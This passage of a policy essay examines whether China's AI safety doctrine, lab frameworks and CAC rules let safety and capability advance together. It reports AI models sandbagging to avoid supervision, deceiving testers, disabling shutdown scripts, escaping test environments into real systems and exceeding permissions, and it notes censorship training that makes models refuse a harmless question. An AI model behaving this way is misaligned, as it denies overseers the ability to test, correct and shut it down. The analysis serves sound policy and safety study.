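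On the safety tests, the base model was already on the diagonal, and the laboratory's training moved it above, into the region that *R²AI* associates with stalled innovation. The base model was below the diagonal on values, and the training brought it closer. The laboratory's claim that SafeWork-R1 aligns more closely with the law than its base model does is therefore true for values but false for the safety tests.

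A larger difficulty is that the researchers trained the model in reasoning as well as safety. It learned from the solutions of stronger models and then practised general tasks, so an improvement in its reasoning is unsurprising. To measure how the safety work affected reasoning, they would have needed a second copy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B that received the same amount of training on general tasks alone. If that copy had scored 75 on the reasoning tests, against SafeWork-R1's 68.9, the safety work would have lowered the score by about six points. The report plots scores from several points in training and describes safety and performance as rising together, but general training continued alongside the safety training, so the plot cannot separate their effects.

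The reported safety gain may also be somewhat too high. The laboratory trained its safety verifier on risk categories chosen to be consistent with evaluation benchmarks, then used the verifier's scores to help train the model. This may have steered the model towards the kinds of risk that such benchmarks cover. The same verifier later judged a test in which attackers tried to talk the model into misbehaving over several turns, and the share of harmless responses rose from 60.6 to 90.2 per cent. The researchers reported that when they read some of the conversations, they found harmful answers to which the verifier had given harm scores that were too low, so the 90.2 per cent figure may be too high.

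### The safety tax in reasoning models

Other researchers have measured the trade-off more directly by training for reasoning and safety in separate steps. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained models to reason, which improved their reasoning but made them less safe. Safety training then restored safety but made the reasoning worse. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Huang and colleagues tried two safety datasets, and the one that made a model safer also harmed its general abilities more.

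*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this tax precisely. Let J₀ be a model's reasoning score just before safety training and J₁ its score afterwards. The tax is J₀ − J₁ if the score falls, and zero if it doesn't. Suppose a model starts at 60, rises to 75 through training in reasoning and falls to 70 through safety training. The tax is five points, even though the model finishes ten points above where it started and its developer can truthfully say that it is safer and more capable than the original. SafeWork-R1's scores compare the finished model with the original, so they cannot rule out such a tax.

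Safety training can also reduce the performance of models that aren't reasoning models. The same survey cites earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The survey's definition says that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. That is stronger than the evidence supports, since training SafeWork-R1 to be brief seems not to have reduced its performance. But the loss is common enough that a developer who claims to have avoided it should have to show how the model performs with and without the safety training.

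Researchers have found several ways to lower the tax. Lin and colleagues had the most success with merging models, which combines the parameters of different versions. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists others:

- Freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training.
- Writing safety examples that draw on what the model already knows about safety.
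- Using safety examples with shorter reasoning, which gave a better trade-off in one study and agrees with what the Shanghai researchers found.

The method in *SAVeR²* starts with examples of reasoning about safety, selects problems of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The goal is to improve safety without any loss of general ability. The 2025 survey found that a slight loss remained even with the methods it reviewed, including merging.

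This evidence supports a modest version of the claim that safety and capability can advance together. Better methods reduce how much capability a developer gives up for safety, sometimes to very little, and the amount depends heavily on the data and the order of training. This loss comes from one kind of safety work, training a finished model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, so we can infer little from it about dangers that come from the model's abilities themselves.

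### Turning the lines into tests

The laboratory addresses those dangers in its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the framework to 18 models from China, the United States and Europe. The paper covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

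In the framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. Testers describe each scenario by where the AI is running, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities the harm would require. The test results place a model in one of three zones. A developer can release a green model as normal and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red model, the framework requires the developer to suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has reduced the risk, wording that leaves open whether training has to stop.

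One cyberattack test gives a model a computer with hacking tools and 40 puzzles from the CyBench benchmark. In each puzzle, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, often by breaking into another system. It gets one run per puzzle, with at most 30 messages and three guesses. The laboratory calculates a safety score by subtracting the share of solved puzzles from 100 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 solved 25 per cent, so its safety score is 75 per cent, while the smallest Llama model solved none and scores 100 per cent.

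On this measure, a model becomes less safe as it gets better at the task. The researchers describe an "inherent trade-off" between capability and safety in these puzzles. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b, for example, solved 5 per cent of the puzzles with its reasoning mode off and 17.5 per cent with it on. Models below a certain level of general ability solved almost none, so the risk appeared only once models could plan several steps ahead.

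Under the AI-45° Law, developers should raise safety and capability together, but this test lowers the safety score as hacking ability rises. A developer can still make a capable model less dangerous by screening users, monitoring what they do or training the model to refuse attackers. A score that counts only solved puzzles gives no credit for screening or monitoring. It measures how much harm the model could do if someone obtained its full abilities. That is useful to know, but it would be better to call it "hazard" than to treat it as the opposite of safety.

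The capability axis is also flawed, because the laboratory rescales each test so that the worst model in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. On GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants, scores ran from 4.9 to 61.2, so a model that scored 33.9 gets 0.52. If a new model scored 90, the older model would drop to 0.34 even though it hadn't changed. The rescaled scores work for ranking models released in the same month, but a developer could not use them to track progress along a diagonal over several years.

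In July 2025 no model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. For most models, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The finding on cyberattacks was out of date by autumn 2026, when GLM-5.3 could attack the Chrome browser. The 30-message limit may also have made the earlier models look less capable than they were.

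Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven risk areas in February 2026 and tested 13 newer models. Reasoning models had become much better at persuasion. Models became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1 to 5 per cent of the training examples for another task were flawed. Telling agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up from their own memories and tools. In one result that favours joint progress, a training method made models harder to manipulate without lowering their general capabilities. It reduced the shift in their stated opinions by up to 62.36 per cent.

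A more precise test can be a worse measure of the danger it is meant to capture. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about red lines for AI that carries out AI research. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, but even supporters saw this problem in writing them. A red line could specify a score on CyBench, for example, but solving a puzzle in a closed environment is not the same as attacking a power company. A vaguer red line would stay closer to the real danger, but developers could argue about whether they had crossed it.

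A developer also cannot suspend deployment of an open-weight model once other people have copies. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a separate framework for such models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### When a safety score is mostly a capability score

A model can also score well on a safety test mainly because it is capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks and found that many of the safety scores closely followed general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety research. However, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, because random numbers would have a low correlation too.

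The Shanghai laboratory published enough scores to repeat the same check on a small scale. The first two rows of the table use the five models it compared with SafeWork-R1, and the third uses all 21 model versions in its 2025 risk tests. A correlation of +1 means safety and capability scores rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

| Safety measure | Capability measure | Correlation |
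|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | Average of five reasoning tests | +0.60 |
| FLAMES, a test of values with hostile Chinese prompts | Average of five reasoning tests | −0.73 |
| Share of CyBench puzzles *not* solved | GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science | −0.85 |

Five models are far too few to establish much, and the FLAMES figure depends largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the five, which scored only 16.8. The third figure is more robust. Still, the figures' differing signs are a reason not to treat "safety" as one quantity. A developer could show that safety rises or falls with capability, depending on which row it published.

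Among the five comparison models, ten more points of capability went with about four more points on the safety tests. At that rate, SafeWork-R1's 7.7-point gain in capability would come with a safety gain of about three points. Its safety score rose by nearly 26 points, so greater capability explains very little of the gain.

### Which kinds of safety rise with capability

Two OpenAI models in the same report allow a closer look. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4o and was considerably more capable.

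| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five reasoning tests | 49.3 | 64.6 |
| Safe answers when a harmless-looking picture and text are dangerous together (SIUO) | 51.8 | 92.9 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Completely harmless answers to hostile Chinese prompts (FLAMES) | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| Questions answered wrongly but with confidence, in search tasks | 28% | 46% |

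OpenAI may have changed its safety training between the two models, so capability may not explain all of these differences. Still, the largest improvement is where one would expect capability to help. A model can recognize that a particular picture makes an innocent question dangerous only if it understands both. It also needs understanding to tell a harmless request from a harmful one. This kind of safety tends to improve with capability, and the joint-progress claim fits it best.

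Greater capability does not reliably help a model refuse a harmful request that it fully understands. GPT-4.1 was no better than GPT-4o at handling hostile Chinese prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much worse than either. A model needs training to resist such prompts, and the research on the safety tax suggests that this training usually reduces capability somewhat, though less with good methods.

A model's ability to know when it is wrong seems to be a third case. GPT-4.1 answered more questions correctly in the search tasks, but it was also confidently wrong more often. *SafeWork-R1* describes accuracy and reliability as goals with an inherent trade-off. Its training method set a reliability target of 0.9 and adjusted the reward throughout, giving reliability more weight whenever the model was below the target. This method puts the balance claim into an algorithm, and it shows that two goals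 that conflict by default can both improve when researchers work on both. Compared with its base model, SafeWork-R1 raised its accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent and reduced its confident errors from 43 to 8 per cent.

The fourth group consists of dangers that grow because a model gets better at tasks such as hacking or persuasion. Safety training can make the model less likely to use these skills for harm, but the skills remain, and anyone who can modify an open-weight model can try to undo that training. To stay equally safe, a developer therefore has to add protection with each more capable model. Some of that protection lies outside the model, where the developer decides who gets access and how closely to monitor them.

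Loss of control depends partly on sandbagging, which these tests can miss. A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do and avoid closer supervision. The 2025 risk tests covered this behaviour. A weak model could hardly manage it, so the problem should grow with capability. It would also distort the measurements, because a model that deliberately failed its CyBench puzzles would look less capable and safer than it was. On the laboratory's chart, the model would move up and to the left, towards the region that represents too much caution under the AI-45° Law.

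## Which kind of safety the doctrine protects

Chinese officials use the term AI *anquan* for at least three aims: political security, which for AI mostly means controlling what models say; protection against ordinary harms such as fraud, data leaks, unsafe products and cyberattacks; and preventing loss of control. They seldom use it to mean the danger of a model that hides its abilities from testers. Whether safety and development support each other depends a good deal on which of these aims an official has in mind.

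### What each aim costs development

Developers spend time and money on political security, because they have to filter training data and test their models' answers. This work does little to limit how capable a model can become. A model that won't discuss democracy in Taiwan can still write software or plan a factory's deliveries, and a company that satisfies the censors can sell to a very large market. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Channing Lee argues that China's security minister sees security as the political condition for further development and adoption.

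Work on ordinary harms has mixed effects on development. Preventing data leaks may make customers trust a product more, but testing delays the launch. The threat of cyberattacks can speed up development because defenders want strong models of their own.

Loss of control is harder to reconcile with development because the danger may come from capability itself. If engineers can build controls that keep up with stronger models, safety work lets development continue. If they can't, the remaining options are to stop making the models stronger or to keep them away from networks and tools, and both hold development back. A government that mostly meant political security by "safety" could therefore sincerely say that safety and development rarely conflict, but it would have more trouble saying so about loss of control.

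### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine. Its Chinese title, as given by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, is a call to fortify the AI security barrier and promote AI's healthy and orderly development. Chen listed six risks. The table presents them in his order, based on the long passages that the finance site JRJ reprinted, and adds the kind of *anquan* each seems to involve.

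| | Risk | What Chen describes | Kind of *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Political security |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber making it cheaper to find and exploit software flaws | Ordinary harm, with a foreign source |
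| 3 | Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mining Chinese data, Chinese users putting sensitive material into foreign AI products, and weaknesses in OpenClaw | Ordinary harm and state secrets |
| 4 | Technological monopoly | Leading countries using blacklists, export controls, standards and closed systems to hold others back | Dependence on rivals |
| 5 | Disruption of social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information and unclear liability | Ordinary harm |
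| 6 | A change in warfare | Algorithms that help armies find and strike targets | Military security |

The six risks Chen lists involve people who use AI against China, use it carelessly or deny it to China. He does not include loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of its operators.

His fourth risk, China's lack of access to technology, also doesn't fit any of the three aims, and development is the cure almost by definition. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had already used *anquan* this way in 2024, when it listed foreign export restrictions among AI's "inherent safety risks", in the same part of the document as biased algorithms and poisoned training data. Under that classification, building Chinese chips counts as improving AI safety.

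Chen's proposals follow from the risks he identifies. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that gives early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he also wants firm Party leadership and regular security guidance for companies and government departments. Chen also calls for more research into chips, development frameworks and software, as well as shared data pools and a national computing network.

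Chen does not propose slowing down. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report, notes that he did not mention the American calls to do so, although Dario Amodei had published his the day before. Laws on research and development could in principle restrain developers, and a platform that watches for foreign hackers might also notice a runaway agent. But they would have to be designed for that purpose, and nothing on Chen's list gives a reason to do so.

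### Loss of control in the three governance frameworks

TC260 has paid more attention to loss of control. It has published three AI safety governance frameworks under the guidance of the CAC, one each September since 2024. None is binding, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can use the latest version as a yardstick to measure companies.

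| Version | Where loss of control appears | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | The last item among the "ethical risks", as a future possibility | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" |
| 2.0 (2025) | A future possibility, and a new governing principle | Sudden "leaps" in intelligence; "vying with humanity for control" |
| 3.0 (2026) | The preface, a governing principle, and the list of flaws in today's models | A "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势); models that deceive testers or refuse instructions |

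TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, after social discrimination and changing views on employment and childbirth. The committee imagines an AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, but its technical measures for ethical risks hardly address this. It asks developers to filter data for discrimination and to equip systems in important sectors with emergency controls, which would help only after somebody had noticed the problem.

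The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a principle. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that TC260 also added basic principles for trustworthy AI, including ultimate human control and aligning AI with human values. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Some of the new language, however, concerned misuse by people. TC260 wrote of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists could obtain it through AI, and a perfectly obedient model could increase that danger.

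The largest change came in 2026, when TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* added behaviour related to loss of control to the flaws of existing models, while keeping loss of control itself among the possible long-term effects of AI. The committee wrote that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cited industry reports of models that had altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately done worse after noticing that they were being tested, or broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 named no company, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in this way in July.

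In 2024, the drafters' list of dangers that call for timely action covered national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026, they had added human survival and development. They also asked for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risks.

The framework's emphasis on innovation hardly changed. The 2024 version gave priority to AI's innovative development, and the 2026 version calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence as its promise of equal emphasis on development and security. None of its five governing principles calls for developers to slow down. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to write the framework, praising regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials, because they leave innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. This approach is sensible for ordinary faults but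 suits loss of control much less well, because the worry there is a mistake that people can no longer correct.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months later, on 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on its website about how to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance, under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It added that during a 智能爆发, usually translated as "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks "threatening human survival" might even appear. TC260 had already mentioned both loss of control and risks to human survival in September, but a leading Party journal carries more political weight than a standards committee.

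The warning takes up one sentence in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is about inequality between countries, slow negotiations and export controls.

Qing Yuan's recommendations are milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for detecting risks, so that innovation and risk control can advance together. Rules should leave industry room to experiment while setting red lines that nobody may cross. Governments should build the system of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response that Xi had called for in July, and keep AI under human control. Poorer countries should get computing power and training. Qing Yuan thinks rivalry between the great powers makes broad agreement unlikely, so cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects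 such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

The essay does not call for a slowdown, and its timetable fits poorly with the danger it describes. If frontier models are already slipping out of human control, joint work on flood warnings is a slow way to begin. Qing Yuan's reason for starting there is that distrust has made cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment very difficult. That may be realistic, but it leaves the most dangerous problems until last.

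Readers disagree about whether the essay signals a change of policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects some of the reactions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious reading is that the essay gives the journal's own view and commits nobody else to it. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which could mean only very fast progress. The stronger translation seems more likely to be what the author intended, since Qing Yuan writes elsewhere in the essay that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

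On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website reran the half of the essay about risks and kept the sentence on human survival, so the editors were not trying to bury the warning. Four days later an essay in *People's Daily* returned to more familiar language, calling safe and controllable AI an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development. An author can evidently now raise the possibility of human extinction in a leading Party journal. Showing a change of policy would take more evidence, such as similar wording in a Central Committee decision, or money and staff for testing.

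### Political control or loss of control

Lee thinks that outsiders misread texts like these when they assume China is having the American debate. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast models should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In Lee's view, the main Chinese tension is between *control* and speed. The Party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy but fears that this will weaken its control over information, data and social order. Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC in the control camp and the NDRC and MIIT in the speed camp, but admits that the camps overlap, since MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling AI content. Frontier-risk researchers have much less power than either camp. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he promises to keep AI under human control.

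Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from the CAC's technical standards. The standards list 31 main safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

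Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, alongside official initiatives. One question to three models is a small test, but it shows how "safety" training can keep a model from answering a harmless question.

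Lee's best evidence is Chen's essay, in which Chen begins with political security and warns, in Lee's account, that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. The essay shows what the Ministry of State Security cares about, but it is weaker evidence about the government as a whole, because one would expect the head of an intelligence service to begin with hostile forces. The day after the essay came out, TC260 published its cases of models refusing to shut down. TC260 answers to the CAC, another agency on Lee's "control" side.

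Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, disagrees that the divide is deep. He told Reuters, in a report that CNA carried, that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and rank them. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports two signs of official concern. China has begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Tse said would be the first of its kind in the world. And on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, the agency that runs China's censorship, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, which is a fairly exact description of loss of control.

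The foreign ministry has been less consistent. On 14 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the American warnings by criticising "fearmongering". A day later he wanted countries to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo may see no contradiction, because he can accept the danger while doubting the motives of the people who warn about it.

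Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress, a finding compatible with both sides. The China Media Project itself published evidence for the rise, in an interview with an expert who said that the Central Committee's July 2024 decision was the first document at so high a level to use "AI safety" to refer to public safety rather than content.

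The two sides rely partly on different evidence. Tse and Sheehan look at what officials write and say, and there concern about loss of control has clearly grown since 2024. Lee and Colville look at what a company must do to stay in business, and there politics still dominates. Chinese developers have to register their public models, but NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that no law requires them to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Lee adds that developers worried about politically sensitive answers will find it hard to give much thought to a distant catastrophe. A binding standard on agents would be the first real evidence that official concern had changed what companies must do.

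### Whether censorship prepares a state for loss of control

China's record of controlling technology gives many people there confidence that the government could control AI too. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. Such a response is conceivable, since the government locked down whole cities during the pandemic.

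Part of this record would help with loss of control. Through registration, the CAC knows who runs the main public services and can make developers take a test before release. If somebody devised a good test for it, China could probably impose that test faster than most countries. Companies already have staff who prepare for official tests and deal with regulators.

Tests that work for censorship may not work for loss of control. A censor knows which answers are forbidden and can check for them by asking. If a model passes all 2,000 questions, and they are a fair sample of what users ask, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it gives forbidden answers to less than 0.15 per cent of questions, or about one in 670. A service that answers ten million questions a day could still produce up to 15,000 forbidden answers daily. The state can tolerate that because it can delete posts and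 punish users afterwards, whereas even one failure might be too many if it involved loss of control.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. A censored chatbot has no incentive to behave differently when tested, but TC260 has now described models that detect a test and change their behaviour. The tester would learn almost nothing from a clean result about how such a model behaves afterwards, however many questions they asked.

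Registration can also come too late to prevent an accident. It happens before a model's public release, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing. A similar accident could happen in a Chinese laboratory before the model reached the CAC. Wang Zhiwei, who works at one of the CAC's technical centres, told CCTV News that China still urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. These problems are easier to test for than deception.

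Officials could stop a system that runs on Chinese servers by cutting the power, provided they noticed the problem in time, but they could not do the same to copies of an open-weight model running abroad. Shutdowns also become more disruptive as AI spreads. Shutting down a chatbot inconveniences its users, but if AI Plus meets its 2030 target, shutting down an AI system might also halt factories, hospitals and government offices.

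## Which rules the Chinese state has been willing to impose

Officials can promise both safety and development in a speech without trading one against the other, but when they draft a rule they have to decide how long companies must wait, what they must spend and which products they can't sell. Those decisions are unusually easy to see in the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, because the agency published a draft in April and a noticeably different final version in July.

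### What changed between April and July 2023

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the final text in English. The table compares the clauses that changed most.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
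|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle | "Healthy development" of generative AI | Equal emphasis on development and security, with "tolerant and cautious" management |
| Research | No exemption | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the mainland public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
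| Assessment before launch | All public services | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Addiction and over-reliance | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
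| Penalties where other laws are silent | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Warnings and orders to correct; suspension of the service |

No developer could have obeyed the draft's accuracy rule, because language models produce likely text and sometimes make things up. A developer whose model answered a million questions a day with 99 per cent accuracy would have broken the rule 10,000 times a day. The final version requires developers to take effective steps to reduce errors. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. The CAC changed the clause on training data in the same way, which was sensible because developers take much of that data from the internet and cannot verify all of it.

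The research exemption may have mattered more for development. The draft's Chinese wording left unclear whether the rules covered a laboratory building a model it had not yet offered to anyone. The final rules clearly exclude companies, universities and institutes in that position, so a company can train a very powerful model, test it and use it internally without a security assessment by the CAC.

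The line on equal emphasis is Article 3 of the final rules. It describes how the state should act, so no company can break it, but it gives officials a reason to interpret the other articles leniently. Two other new articles encourage companies to find uses for generative AI and promise support for chips, computing power and public training data.

Several pressures pushed the CAC towards these changes. Sun and Zeng attribute some of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to MIIT. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but it issued the final rules with six other agencies, including the NDRC and MIIT, whose task is to promote AI. The leadership, eager to revive growth, was also ending its long crackdown on technology companies.

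The Carnegie Endowment identifies Chinese leaders' view of their country's position in AI as another influence. They felt much less confident after ChatGPT's release than after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. If that affected the 2023 rules, the capacity claim helped shape them, since officials accepted looser safety duties because they feared falling behind. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final rules more tolerant of "immature" AI services.

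The CAC hardly softened the political clauses. Both the draft and the final version require AI services to uphold core socialist values and ban content that incites subversion or separatism. The final version also bans content that harms the nation's image, and it requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not. Sun and Zeng read the new inspection clause as obliging companies to hand over actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions. Another new clause allows the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

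Some of the softening did not reduce safety, because it changed rules that nobody could have followed. Other changes were concessions to business. Adults lost the protection against addiction, and users of all ages lost the explicit ban on profiling, although companies could have complied with it. The balance claim fits those two changes better than any claim that safety and development help each other.

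### What a public model has to pass

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public now has to follow the 2023 rules and three national standards that took effect in November 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, describes the standards in some detail. Together they produce roughly this sequence:

1. The company decides whether its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot almost certainly could, so it needs a security assessment.
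2. It filters its training data for the 31 risks in the standards, which range from political content to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights.
3. It fine-tunes the model on at least 200 examples for each risk, or 6,200 in all.
4. It asks the model thousands of test questions. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, explains that the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of them. A service that works in several languages needs tests in those languages.
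5. It sets up filters that check users' requests and the model's answers while the service is running.
6. It submits the security assessment and registers its algorithm with the CAC. The paperwork includes its lists of forbidden keywords and its test questions.
7. After approval and release, it labels AI-generated content, removes and reports illegal material, and cooperates with inspections.

The standards are officially only "recommended", but a company must submit the documents they describe when it registers, so in practice it cannot ignore them. Companies do much of the testing themselves, and regulators review the results.

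The state's pass mark allows some wrong answers, even on political content. With the minimum bank of 2,000 questions, a model could get 200 wrong and still pass, though the filters in the fifth step should catch some of those answers in actual use. Requiring perfect answers would have kept every chatbot off the market, so the regulators settled for a pass mark that companies could reach.

They made a similar change to the rules on annotation, the work of labelling examples for a model to learn from. An earlier draft required 30 per cent of annotations to concern safety. The final standard requires 3 per cent, plus the minimum of 200 examples per risk. A company with 100,000 annotated examples would have needed 30,000 on safety under the draft. Under the final standard it would need 6,200, because the minimums for each risk add up to more than 3 per cent. The company could spend most of the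 saved effort on making the model more capable.

The CAC next turned to labelling. In September 2024 it published a draft that called for AI-generated content to carry both a visible mark and one hidden in the file for software to detect, according to AI Safety in China. The draft also asked online platforms to add warnings to synthetic content that users post. The labelling duty has applied to text, images, audio and video since September 2025. This rule is easy to adopt for a government that wants both safety and growth, because labels do not make models less capable. It does less to stop fraudsters, who have good reason to remove the labels.

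The revised Cybersecurity Law then brought AI into a national statute in January 2026. It includes both support for research and safety oversight, without ranking one above the other. According to Global Times, the revision also ties the law more closely to those on data security and personal information. These aims are general, so a company still has to consult the CAC's rules and the technical standards to find out whether its chatbot will pass.

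Courts can also punish developers for what their products generate. People's Daily reports that two people in Shanghai received prison sentences, one of four years and the other of 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. Their appeal was still before a higher court in January 2026.

### Targets for adoption and rules for agents

While the CAC was adding duties, the State Council was trying to get AI into as much of the economy as possible. Local governments adopted the penetration targets from the council's AI Plus policy of August 2025. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's five-year AI plan, repeats the target of over 90 per cent penetration for devices and agents by 2030 and aims for core industries of the "intelligent economy" worth more than 250 billion yuan. For safety, the city wants a governance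 system and regulatory framework that are "basically sound" by 2030. The first two targets are measurable, but it would be hard to prove that the city had missed the third.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT tried to bring the two efforts together in their May 2026 policy on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the policy as a way to carry out AI Plus. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says the aim is for development and security to "mutually reinforce each other". The official also names the risks that make this necessary: leaks of private data, agents that exceed their permissions, and loss of control over agents' behaviour.

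The policy's main safety idea is to sort an agent's decisions into three groups. According to the policy digest *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, only the user may make some decisions, the agent may make others once the user has authorised them, and it may make the rest by itself. For example, an AI agent that books travel might compare flights by itself, buy a ticket after the user approves the price, and leave the signing of a contract to the user. Users keep the right to know what the agent has decided and have the final say.

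Sorting decisions by importance is a reasonable way to handle a real conflict between safety and usefulness. An agent that never asks permission can empty a bank account, but one that asks at every step is not very useful. This approach preserves most of the agent's usefulness if someone sorts the decisions correctly and the agent respects the limits, though a careless user could still approve everything.

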